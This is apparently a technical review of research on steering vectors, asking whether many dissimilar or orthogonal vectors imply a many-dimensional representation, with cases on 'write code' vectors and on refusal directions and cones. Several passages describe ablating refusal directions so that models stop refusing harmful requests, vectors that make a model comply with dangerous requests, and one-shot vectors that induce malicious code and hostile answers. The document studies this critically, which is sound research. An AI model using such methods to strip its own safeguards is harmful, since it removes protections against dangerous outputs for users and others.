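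That result is unsurprising, because v + v⊥ still contains all of v. When v⊥ has length 1, the cosine between v and v + v⊥ is |v|/√(|v|² + 1), which is 0.71 if v has length 1 and 0.995 if v has length 10. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report the length of v, but they compute v as a plain average, without rescaling. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an average length of 16.4 for vectors that make the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 perform various tasks. At that length the cosine would be 0.998, and the test would compare two almost identical vectors. Trait vectors may be shorter, so this is an estimate.

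The test would probably succeed even if the trait depended on a single readout direction. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length one typically has a component of about 0.016 along any given direction. A vector of length 16.4 whose cosine with the readout direction is 0.3 has a component of 4.9 along it, so adding the random vector would change that component by about 0.3%.

If v was short instead, both vectors might have been too weak to do much. Scores for unsteered output would settle this, but the paper gives them only as the zero-strength points on plotted curves, not in its tables. An earlier version of the paper, which used simpler word-based scores and studied humour alongside formality and politeness, also tested v⊥ without v. It reports that v⊥ had 95.6% to 101.5% of the effect of v, and presents this as evidence that orthogonal vectors steer equally well. If those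 percentages are ratios of raw scores, two vectors that leave a formality score of 0.88 unchanged would also give 100%.

The comparison of extraction methods avoids the overlap problem, since the second vector is not built from the first. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise the Llama sentiment vectors, whose cosine is −0.54. These vectors are about 123 degrees apart, though the paper describes them as pointing in nearly opposite directions. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the second vector could equally well be reversed, which would make the cosine +0.54. None of the ten pairs is as close to orthogonal as random vectors usually are. The smallest cosine in magnitude, 0.084, is more than five times the spread expected by chance. The similar scores would be strong evidence that many different vectors work if each vector clearly changed the trait, but the comparison again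 lacks the unsteered scores needed to check this. With 100 prompts, the values of d are also too uncertain to establish equivalence.

It is not well established that the null space exists in a language model. The example with three coordinates and two outputs must have one because it has fewer outputs than coordinates, but a language model has far more possible tokens than coordinates, so that argument doesn't apply. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how activations varied over 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, this method can find at most 199 directions of variation, however many the model uses. It also doesn't measure how changes to the activations affect the output, which is what J describes. Pushing along a direction in which activations hardly ever vary could still have a large effect. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so v0 would have to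 lie in the null space for all of them.

One of their results shows that random orthogonal vectors are mostly outside the null space. In an appendix, they gave v⊥ the same length as v and found that it changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would barely change them. A more direct test would compute v0 from J, scale it to the length of v, and compare the outputs under v, v + v0 and v0 alone with normal output on new prompts.

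A weaker version of their conclusion holds without any assumption about the null space of J. Suppose the success test is one average score over a fixed set of prompts. To first order, adding v changes that score by g·v, where g is the score's gradient. Adding any vector orthogonal to g to v does not change this first-order effect, which leaves d − 1 free dimensions, or 4,095 in Llama 3.1 8B, so success on this test cannot identify a unique steering vector. But this freedom exists even when the behaviour depends on a single readout direction, so it is not evidence that the representation has many dimensions.

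## Steering vectors: how many orthogonal vectors one direction allows

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main test compared pairs of vectors that almost coincide. A harder question is whether vectors at right angles to each other can each produce the same behaviour alone. Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, reported hundreds that do this in one small model. A single readout direction can allow just as many, so their number is weak evidence that the model represents "write code" in hundreds of dimensions. The results of averaging the vectors are more informative.

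### The "write code" experiment

The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. Jacob G-W started with a base vector from MELBO, Mack and Turner's method of searching for vectors of a fixed length that cause a large change in later activations. MELBO has no target behaviour, so the researcher has to read the model's outputs to find out what each vector does. The base vector had a length of 7 and made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8.

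The next step was a search for orthogonal vectors with the same effect. Let z(v) be the activation at layer 16, averaged over token positions, when v is added at layer 8. Gradient descent adjusted a new vector v to bring z(v) close to z(base vector). After each step, the procedure removed any part of v that overlapped with the base vector or with a vector it had already found. The search therefore selected vectors for reproducing the base vector's effect on layer 16, with code as a by-product. A vector that made the model write code through a different layer-16 state would have counted as a failure.

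The search produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths began to shrink to zero. The post shows their effects on a request for dangerous instructions, which the model normally refuses. Most of the first 800 or so made it reply with code, usually in Python and often broken. After that, the vectors produced code less consistently. From about the 1,032nd vector, most outputs were refusals or ordinary compliance with the request.

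Jacob G-W judged the outputs by reading them, so the count is approximate. The post also reports that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities under each vector and under the base vector stayed close to zero until about the 700th vector, but this was measured at only one token position in one prompt. The post states that the behaviour carries over to other kinds of prompt but gives no scores.

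The new vectors were much longer than the base vector, with lengths of about 20. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual. Averaging the new vectors also mostly failed to make the model write code. The average of the first two sometimes produced code, sometimes a refusal and sometimes a mixture. The average of the first three made the model comply without writing code, and the average of the first 20 produced a refusal.

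### The bound

Suppose the behaviour depends on one readout direction, the unit vector u, and a steering vector v succeeds whenever its projection v·u is at least a threshold τ. How many mutually orthogonal vectors of length R can succeed?

In a plane, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with the diagonal between them. In three dimensions, each of the three axes has a cosine of 0.58 with the diagonal, and in k dimensions each of the k axes has a cosine of 1/√k. Many orthogonal vectors can therefore have a component along the same direction, as long as each component is small.

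No other arrangement does better. Dividing each steering vector by R gives orthogonal vectors e₁, …, eₖ of length one. Bessel's inequality, a relative of Pythagoras's theorem, limits the sum of their squared projections on u to the squared length of u, which is 1:

(e₁·u)² + … + (eₖ·u)² ≤ 1

Success requires each eᵢ·u to be at least τ/R. The sum is then at least k(τ/R)², so

k ≤ (R/τ)²

The number of vectors also cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

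Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved the same bound, and showed that it can be reached, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, a study of small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. They started from a single direction, the gradient of the network's loss, and built sets of orthogonal changes that each had a component along it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an average of 44 orthogonal changes per image fooled one network, and for the most vulnerable images over 200 did. The changes in each set had a cosine similarity of zero with one another, even though the researchers had built them all from one vector.

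In the "write code" experiment, R is about 20 and k about 800, so τ can be at most 20/√800, or 0.71. At that threshold, each of the 800 vectors needs a cosine of only 0.035 with the readout direction. The base vector is shorter, so it needs a larger cosine, 0.71/7 or about 0.10. That is still small for a vector that steers well, and MELBO was not optimizing for code.

This account also explains why the orthogonal vectors have to be long. Only a small part of each lies along u, so shortening one from 20 to 7 would cut its projection onto u from 0.71 to 0.25, well below the threshold.

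The bound applies only if the vectors are almost exactly orthogonal. If the cosines between them could be as high as (τ/R)², which is 0.00125 here, up to 2,047 vectors could succeed. The search kept overlaps within rounding error of zero, so the bound applies to its results. It does not apply to vectors with pairwise cosines around 0.05, even though researchers often call such vectors nearly orthogonal.

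### What else one direction would require

With a threshold as low as 0.71, about 5% of random vectors of length 20 should make the model write code, which researchers could test. The projection of a random vector of length R on u has a standard deviation of R/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.44 here for R = 20, so the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero.

More generally, if the threshold is z standard deviations above zero, the bound becomes k ≤ d/z². Suppose someone tried 1,000 random vectors of length 20 and none worked. The true success rate would then probably be below 0.3%, which puts z above about 2.75 and limits a single direction to about 270 orthogonal vectors. The post does not report this control, which would be easy to run and could rule out the simplest explanation.

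The account also works only if most of each vector has no effect, because with a cosine of 0.035, more than 99.8% of a vector's squared length is at right angles to u. A null space like the one Venkatesh and Kurapath propose could contain that much of each vector, but random vectors changed the logits considerably in their own experiment. A commenter on the post had found that, in GPT-2, uniformly random directions have much less effect than random directions that match how real activations vary. This suggests that many directions have little effect, but it doesn't show how many.

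The search method poses a further difficulty, because if the readout were linear, gradient descent starting near zero would move almost straight along u. The first new vector would then be short and would use up most of u, leaving little for the others. Searches that each began from a long random vector would be more likely to produce hundreds of long vectors, each with a small component along u.

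### The averaging test

Averaging tests the linear account more directly. If several vectors each have a projection of at least τ on u, so does their average, because the projection of an average is the average of the projections. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length R has length R/√n, but averaging shrinks only the part at right angles to u. If a single linear readout with a threshold determined the behaviour, the average of 20 coding vectors would therefore produce code, but in the experiment it produced a refusal.

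This counts against every account in which the later layers respond linearly, whatever the number of dimensions. Suppose that the vectors v₁, …, vₙ each change the logits by the same amount, so that Jvᵢ = c for every i, where J is the Jacobian. Then

J(v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = c

The average of the vectors has the same effect as each vector alone, whether J responds to one direction or to a thousand. The near-zero divergences suggest that the first few hundred vectors had almost the same effect on the next token, so this prediction applies to them.

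The non-linearity that makes averaging fail must come between layer 8 and the logits. The final conversion of logits into probabilities is also non-linear, but it can't explain the failure. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which steering changes the logits linearly. As steering gets stronger in this model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, and the probabilities of most individual tokens rise to a peak and then fall. But two vectors that change the logits equally still produce the same probabilities, and so does their average.

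A commenter on the post pointed out that the average of 20 vectors has a length of only about 4.5, while the individual vectors already stop working when scaled down to 7. The author then multiplied averages of the first n coding vectors by √n, which gives them the same length as the individual vectors, and the model wrote code again. This worked less consistently for other behaviours. For example, some vectors made the model set science and maths problems, but their rescaled averages sometimes did this and sometimes made it comply with the dangerous request instead.

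The restored averages help to choose between non-linear explanations. Each vector may trigger its own route to writing code, with its own threshold. The plain average of n vectors contains each one at a length of 20/n. For three vectors this is below 7, so the average should fail, as it did. The restored average contains each vector at a length of 20/√n, which is below 7 for nine or more vectors. If the routes are separate, restored averages of that many vectors should also fail.

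Another possibility is that the effect depends on the sum of the squares of the amounts added along the different directions. This sum is 400 for one vector of length 20 and 49 when that vector is shortened to 7. It is 20 for the average of 20 vectors, but scaling that average back up to length 20 restores it to 400. The averages of two and three vectors give 200 and 133, which fits the order in which the code disappeared.

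A single readout direction can also fit the results if the vector's length has an effect of its own. Qwen1.5, like some other models, divides the residual stream by a multiple of its length, so adding a long vector shrinks the influence of whatever was there before. Suppose, for illustration, that the original activation has a length of 10 and the added vector is orthogonal to it. After the division, a vector of length 20 would shrink the original part to 45% of its normal size, while the plain average of 20 such vectors would leave it at 91%. Long vectors might therefore weaken the model's usual refusal by diluting it, while their small component along u produces the code.

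| Account | One vector shortened to 7 | Average of 20 vectors | Average of 20 restored to length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear readout with a threshold | No code | Code | Code |
| Separate routes, each with a threshold | No code | No code | No code |
| Effect depends on squared amounts | No code | No code | Code |
| One readout, with dilution by length | No code | No code | Code |

The observed pattern matches the last two rows if restored averages of nine or more vectors work as well as averages of fewer. The match is suggestive at best, because the evidence is a sample of answers that the author read, most of them responses to a request that the model would normally refuse.

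One further experiment would be to reverse the sign of a vector. This leaves its squares unchanged, so the model should still produce code if the effect depends on squares alone, but not if it depends on the projection onto a single readout. Researchers could also shorten individual vectors to 14.1, 11.5 and 4.5, the lengths of the averages of two, three and 20 vectors. If the outputs changed as they did for the averages, length would be enough to explain why averaging failed.

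### Redundant features or unnatural inputs

Jacob G-W offers two hypotheses and doubts both. The first is that a model that stores features in superposition might have several orthogonal directions for a common feature such as code, and use whichever interferes least with the other features active at the time. If so, more common features should have more steering vectors that work.

The post's other results seem to be evidence against this prediction, although they first appeared to support it. The author also ran the search from vectors that made the model speak as an alien species, set science and maths problems, or comply with requests it would normally refuse. Many vectors met the divergence criterion for code and for compliance, but few did for aliens and science problems. After reading more of the outputs, however, the author found that roughly 800 vectors seemed to work for those two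 behaviours as well. These similar counts suggest that the number depends more on the model or the search method than on how common the feature is.

It is also hard to treat every vector as a dedicated feature. Three behaviours with 800 directions each would need 2,400 dimensions for all the directions to be independent, and the model has 2,048. Superposition allows features to overlap, so redundancy is still possible, but each of three rather arbitrary behaviours would then take up a large share of the model's space. Jacob G-W also doubts that a model would need 800 copies of one feature.

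The second hypothesis is that the vectors work by pushing activations into states that normal inputs never produce, which would make them degenerate solutions. Their length supports this, but the search had no penalty for length, so shorter vectors might exist. The post gives two arguments against the hypothesis. The first is that the divergence results differed between behaviours, but the later reading of the outputs undermined this argument. The second is that the vectors work on several kinds of prompt. This is also weak, because a vector that forces later layers into an unusual state could do so on many prompts.

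One reader of the post argued that the result should not be surprising, because the layers between 8 and 16 are non-linear and can map orthogonal inputs to nearly parallel outputs. To check this, the reader asked the model a harmless question about feeding a cat while adding different coding vectors. The resulting activations at layer 16 were highly similar, while those under random vectors were not. The search had selected the coding vectors for this similarity, so the useful finding is that it carried over to an unrelated prompt.

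A second reader suggested that each vector represents a different token common in code, and that the model writes code to use that token. This would explain why averaging the vectors failed, since an average of several tokens need not correspond to any token. But vectors that promoted different tokens immediately would give different next-token probabilities, and the divergences were close to zero. The suggestion can therefore be right only if the tokens come later in the answer.

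A third explanation was that combining the vectors strengthens the signal that the model is about to write code for something dangerous, which triggers a refusal. The restored averages count against this, because they add more of the same combined vector than the plain averages do, yet the model still writes code.

Jacob G-W proposes letting the model write code normally many times and checking whether any of the orthogonal vectors is strongly present in the residual stream. If the model uses these directions as redundant features, some of them should appear strongly there.

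### Starting from a better vector

A reader also suggested repeating the search from a vector trained on examples of the behaviour. Such a vector should lie closer to the readout direction u, if there is one, and leave less of u for vectors orthogonal to it. The base vector has a cosine of 0.10 with u, which leaves 99% of u's squared length available to orthogonal vectors. A vector with a cosine of 0.9 would leave 19%, and no vector orthogonal to it could have a cosine above 0.44 with u.

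Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to maths problems. At each of layers 14 and 15, they then trained a second vector constrained to be orthogonal to the first. Neither second vector performed as well as the original. This could be because the original already lay close to a single useful direction, or because training under the constraint is harder, and two attempts are too few to tell. The result does show that equally good orthogonal vectors are not always easy to find.

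The same study shows that vectors can pass the same success test for different reasons. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It mainly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about 75% of the vector's benefit. The vector at the second-to-last layer worked mostly through the final MLP and also promoted words such as "calculations".

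### Vectors from different training runs and examples

Training can produce dissimilar vectors even when it doesn't require them to be orthogonal. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that let Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, identify what a codename stood for. In one task, the codename stood for a mathematical function, and the training data showed only its inputs and outputs. When the researchers added the vector at the codename's last token, the model could describe the function in words or code.

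They repeated the training five times for one function, changing only the random seed, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. The vectors were also unlike the average activation for the function's real name minus the average for the codename, the obvious candidate, which also worked well in early layers. Since the task and data were the same each time, the differences between the trained vectors came from chance in training, and explaining them does not require five different parts of the representation.

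The choice of prompts has a similar effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors computed from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. Each type also had the opposite effect on many samples, so different vectors may work on different inputs.

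Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, trained each vector on a single example. The model was Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which has 5,120 dimensions in its residual stream. Each of four vectors made the model continue an ordinary programming task with a different piece of malicious code. Each also made harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions more likely when added together with another vector that reduced refusals. The refusal-reducing vector had a much smaller effect alone.

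The cosines between the four vectors ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. These are low for vectors with similar effects, but much higher than the 0.014 or so typical of random vectors in that space. A single shared direction could explain the overlap. If each vector had a cosine of 0.52 with that direction and the vectors were otherwise unrelated, the cosine between any two would be 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.27.

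A shared direction would also make averaging work better than it did for the orthogonal coding vectors. If the four vectors had equal lengths, their average would keep 67% of that length, compared with 50% for orthogonal vectors, and its cosine with the shared direction would be 0.77, compared with 0.52 for a single vector. In a quick check after publishing the results, Dunefsky skimmed some samples and found that the average still produced harmful answers. This supports a shared direction but doesn't measure how much of the effect remains.

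A fifth vector, trained on a hostile reply in plain English instead of code, had cosines of 0.08 to 0.11 with the other four. It also appeared to produce harmful answers, although Dunefsky looked at only a few. The cosines are small, but still more than five times the typical chance value. Overlaps of this size can matter, because in the "write code" calculation a cosine of 0.10 with the readout was enough for the base vector to succeed.

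The four vectors' effects differed in detail. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used words containing "surveil" in 27 of 100 answers with one vector and in 2 of 100 with another. As Dunefsky increased the strength of one vector, most answers were harmless at first, then more became hostile in a general way, and finally many were about code and hacking, the subject of the vector's training example.

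## Refusal: testing whether different vectors act through the same later steps

If dissimilar vectors work through a shared mechanism, the evidence for it lies in the layers after the one where they are added. Researchers have examined this most closely for refusal, when a chat model declines a request. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but models also refuse requests that are impossible or incomplete, or that require information they lack.

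### The single-direction result

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones, at every layer and several token positions, and kept the vector that worked best. Ablating its direction throughout the network greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

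Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments support this in the interventional sense of those words. The word "single" in the title suggests the stronger claim that no other direction would have the same effect. Their method could not have tested that claim, because it keeps one vector per model and does not look for a second.

### Cones of refusal directions

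Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did look for others. They used gradient descent to find directions that change refusal both when added and when ablated, and whose ablation has little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then searched for whole sets of such directions, built from orthogonal vectors b₁, …, bₖ of length one:

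r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, where no λᵢ is negative and at least one is positive

In two dimensions this set is the quarter of the plane between two axes, and in general it is a cone. The goal of the search is a cone in which every vector affects refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it. They concluded that models encode refusal in multi-dimensional cones rather than along one direction.

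A single linear readout would produce the same cones for vectors that a researcher adds. Like the "write code" vectors, the k basis vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√k with one readout direction u. A vector of length one in the cone, with weights λ₁, …, λₖ on the basis vectors, then has a cosine of (λ₁ + … + λₖ)/√k with u. The weights are non-negative and their squares sum to 1, so they sum to at least 1. In five dimensions, every vector in the cone has a cosine between 0.45 and 1 with u, and the basis vectors have the lowest. This is the (R/τ)² bound in another form. It also fits the findings that the basis vectors tended to fail first and that the weakest vectors in a cone got weaker as its dimension grew.

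The cones also had to work under ablation, which is harder to explain this way. If an activation contained only a refusal signal along u, ablating a basis vector of a five-dimensional cone would remove only 0.45², or 20%, of that signal. But activations also contain large components that hardly change between inputs, and an optimiser can find vectors that use them. Suppose an activation h has 2 units along u and 20 along a constant direction w, and that r has a cosine of 0.5 with u and 0.2 with w. Then r·h = 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, and ablating r lowers the amount along u by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 units that were there. Most of the drop comes from the constant component, so the ablation works like subtracting a fixed vector. To check for this, a researcher could set r·h to its average on harmless requests instead of to zero. In the example, the drop would shrink from 2.5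 to 0.5.

The search was also biased toward directions that reproduce the effects of the difference-in-means direction, because Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target responses by intervening on that direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Ablating a direction v doesn't change the activation's component along an orthogonal direction r at the point of the ablation, but it can change that component in later layers. Those layers take the altered vector as input, and what they add to the residual stream can have a component along r. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction and measured the cosine of each with the activations on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction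 reduced the other's cosine with the activations in later layers.

This can happen if the model computes one quantity from the other. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separable directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. They took the harmfulness direction from the instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens after it. If a model decides whether to refuse partly from harmfulness, ablating the harmfulness direction should weaken the refusal signal, whatever the angle between the two directions.

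Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions r and v meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(h, r) = cos(h with v ablated, r)

and the same holds with r and v exchanged. They added a penalty for violations to their search and found several directions per model that roughly satisfied the condition and affected refusal more than random vectors did. Each further direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last.

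Representational independence concerns only r and v, not what later layers do with them. Suppose a later layer computes q = r·h + v·h and writes q along a third direction, and the model refuses if q is high enough. Ablating v leaves r·h unchanged at every layer, and ablating r leaves v·h unchanged. The two directions are then representationally independent, apart from small changes in the length of h that affect the cosines, yet both influence refusal only through q. The condition therefore shows that neither direction works by changing the other, but it does not rule out a shared downstream bottleneck.

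### What joint ablation adds

Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by ablating several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The effect on refusal grew with the number of directions, though with diminishing gains. With four or more, it exceeded the effect of ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement. They took the growing effect as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal rather than versions of a single mechanism.

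The growth shows that the directions are not duplicates, but it would also occur if each direction carried part of one later quantity. Suppose a model refuses whenever this quantity, q, is at least 1, and that q is spread evenly between 1 and 3 over 100 harmful requests. If ablating four directions lowers q by 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then ablating the first one, two, three and four in that order stops 40, 65, 80 and 90 refusals. The effect grows with diminishing returns, as in the experiment, although q alone determines whether the model refuses.

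Two other results can be read the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, different vectors from a four-dimensional cone worked best on different prompts. This could mean that the vectors affect different mechanisms, or that the share of q each one carries varies between prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that optimised text could reduce the activations' component along one independent direction. This is some evidence against that direction being a purely artificial route, because inputs can affect it, but optimised text is not ordinary input.

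### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, based on the reason for refusing, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that leave out necessary information, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat it as a person. One consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

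In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. The directions could still share a large component, since the published cosines imply that the average of all eleven has a cosine of between 0.57 and 0.96 with each of them. The method probably accounts for some of this overlap, because ten of the eleven directions were computed using harmless prompts from the same pool.

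All eleven of these directions had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues steered with them. At the strength used for the main Gemma results, each made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of harmless ones. With rates so close to 100%, even large differences between the directions could go unnoticed.

The intermediate strengths are more informative. Six of the directions each had a strength at which Gemma refused 65% to 71% of harmless requests. At those strengths, it also refused 95% to 100% of the requests it should refuse, even though three of the directions needed twice the strength of the others. A shared later quantity would explain this. The directions would differ in how far a given strength moves that quantity, but moving it by the same amount would have the same effect. The evidence is limited because the refusal rate for requests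 Gemma should refuse is still near its ceiling.

The average of the eleven directions is not a good candidate for that quantity. The direction from harmless requests that sound dangerous has the lowest cosine with the average, 0.57, yet at a strength of 30 it made Gemma refuse 65% of harmless requests. The direction from the safety category of the CoCoNot benchmark has the highest cosine, 0.96, and made Gemma refuse only 56% at the same strength.

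The directions also affected how the models refused. Joad and colleagues sorted the steered responses to 25 prompts per direction by the reason given. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every response from Gemma cited its limitations as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% said the request was unclear, and with the one for hate speech, 72% gave safety or ethical reasons. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where the direction for treating the model as a person mostly produced refusals on safety grounds. Gemma's responses show that the vectors cannot all act through one number that fixes the whole response, though they may still act through one that determines whether the model refuses.

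*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found a large shared component between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds. It reports that the shift in activations for each type has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on a common direction and a type-specific remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. The squares of the two figures add up to about 1, so the remainder is not separate evidence. If the common direction lies midway between the two shifts, their cosine similarity is about 0.69 to 0.81.

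Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects of their directions to a core of shared sparse-autoencoder latents. At each of three layers in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 latents whose activity best separated refused from answered prompts in each of eleven categories. Between 878 and 893 latents, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. These counts may exaggerate the overlap. Most latents are zero on any given token, so lists this long could include many that hardly distinguish the prompts and whose ranking has little to do with refusal.

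### Why adding and removing give different answers

The effects of ablation were less uniform than those of steering. Joad and colleagues ablated one direction derived from safety prompts, then tested Gemma on 47 requests per category that it normally refuses. Gemma still refused at most 15% of the requests in the safety categories, but 34% to 45% in the four categories unrelated to safety. The paper gives a range of 30% to 50% for those four categories across models, although some of the rates for Llama and Qwen are lower, down to 11%. The rates for those two models are also hard to interpret, because the researchers chose the requests based on what Gemma refuses, not on what Llama or Qwen refuses.

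The remaining refusals suggest that the safety direction is not the only one that matters, and Joad and colleagues infer that other kinds of refusal rely on additional components. These components could still feed the same readout. Suppose a model refuses when the first coordinate of its activation is at least 1, and consider two directions:

a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.8, −0.6)

The cosine between a and b is 0.28. Adding 2a or 2b to a zero activation raises the first coordinate to 1.6, so both vectors cause a refusal. Suppose that unsafe requests produce the activation 2a and incomplete requests produce 2b. Ablating a reduces the first activation to zero and stops the refusal. The same ablation changes the second from (1.6, −1.2) to about (1.15, −1.54), and the model still refuses. Even if adding a direction moves the readout far enough to cause a refusal, ablation can show that the readout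 did not depend on that direction for a particular request.

Strength also matters, because a researcher can add as much of a vector as it takes to produce a refusal, but ablation removes only what is already there. Redundancy would lead to the same asymmetry. In the example, ablating the first coordinate would stop both kinds of refusal, but if the routes were separate and redundant, ablating no single coordinate would do so.

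The asymmetry was even larger when Joad and colleagues ablated each category direction separately in Gemma and tested the effect on 227 refused requests from all categories. All eleven directions had caused refusals when added, but ablating any one of ten stopped fewer than 5% of the refusals, and ablating the eleventh stopped 14%. One of those ten was a direction for general safety, which stopped about 2%. Two directions derived from safety prompts can therefore have very different effects when ablated, so a failed ablation is poor evidence that a category has its own mechanism.

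A direction computed from a mixture of all the categories had a broader effect, which Joad and colleagues present as evidence of a shared core. Their main table gives 81% for this direction in Gemma, but according to the appendix, that figure is the best of five attempts with a different selection of prompts, and the average for the mixture is 46%. There seems to be a shared component, but the main table overstates how reliably the mixture captures it.

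### Tracing the steps after a vector

Similar behaviour under steering is only indirect evidence that different vectors act through the same later steps. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced those steps directly in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. They compared three kinds of refusal vector in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B: a difference in means, a vector trained to make chosen responses more likely, and a vector trained on pairs of responses that differ in whether the model refuses. In each model they added all three at the same layer. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42, which is low for vectors with the same effect but well above chance.

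To trace a vector's effect through the model, Cheng and colleagues ran the model on the same text with and without steering. For each connection between components from the steered layer onwards, they estimated how much giving it its steered value in the unsteered run would favour the steered model's next token. They calculated this score by multiplying the change in the signal along the connection by the gradient of the logit difference, averaged over ten steering strengths from weak to full. They then averaged the scores over all response positions where the steered and unsteered models preferred different tokens, and built a circuit from the highest-scoring connections.

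They then steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit C at its unsteered value. Their measure of success was

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

where m is the logit difference when steering can act through the circuit, through no connections or through all of them. For the difference-in-means vector, circuits with about 10% of the connections in Gemma and 11% in Llama reached 85% faithfulness. The connections left out of a circuit had almost no effect without it.

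The circuits for the three kinds of vector shared about 90% of their connections. Cheng and colleagues calculate this overlap by dividing the number of shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives higher values than intersection over union. For circuits of equal size, 90% on their measure is about 82% intersection over union. Two random circuits that each contain a tenth of the connections would score about 10% on their measure.

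A connection shared by two circuits can have a different function in each, so Cheng and colleagues also swapped the circuits. They steered with one vector but let it act only through the circuit found for another, and most of the effect remained for every combination. Random circuits of twice the size, used as a control, reached less than 10% faithfulness.

This is strong evidence that the vectors depend on the same connections, but the random control doesn't show that those connections are specific to refusal. Some connections may carry a large share of any change made at that layer. Vectors for an unrelated behaviour, added at the same layer, would be a better comparison. If their circuits overlapped with the refusal circuits by 80%, an overlap of 90% among refusal vectors would be much weaker evidence of connections specific to refusal. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) raises a similar question, because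 it reports an average overlap of 0.57 between circuits for five categories of refusal and interprets this as a largely shared subnetwork. The selected parts are concentrated in the early layers and the final one, which would raise the overlap expected by chance.

Cheng and colleagues also steered the model while holding parts of attention at their unsteered values. Holding the weights that heads give to earlier tokens fixed reduced the effect of steering by only 9% on average, while holding the copied content fixed reduced it by 64%. The vectors therefore mainly change what the heads copy from earlier tokens, rather than how much weight they give each token. If the weights stay fixed, a head's output depends almost linearly on its input, apart from the rescaling before each module. Averaging the three vectors might therefore work better than averaging Jacob G-W's "write code" vectors did,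 although the MLPs also contribute and are non-linear.

Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, if they chose the entries by estimated contribution. The most important entries overlapped between the three vectors more than chance would predict. Setting about 40% of entries to zero at random also did little harm, which they take as a sign that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many dimensions. A single readout direction would also produce this result if the vector was stronger than it needed to be, because removing 40% of the entries at random leaves about 60% of the vector's projection on any fixed direction, which may be enough.

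### When the vectors enter at different layers

Cheng and colleagues tested only one steering layer per model. Vectors added at the same layer pass through the same remaining components, which makes a shared route more likely. Sinii and colleagues' study of maths steering shows how much the result can change with the layer.

Sinii and colleagues trained one vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and most of these improved accuracy by similar amounts. The vectors at layers 4 and 26 raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 14.3 to 36.7 and 36.9 respectively. An early vector might work by turning into a later layer's vector as it passes through the network. To test this, they recorded how each vector changed the activations at every later layer and compared the change with the vector trained for that layer. They found that the early vectors were not simply turning into the later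 ones. For the vector at layer 14, the cosine was 0.53 one layer later but only 0.13 after five layers.

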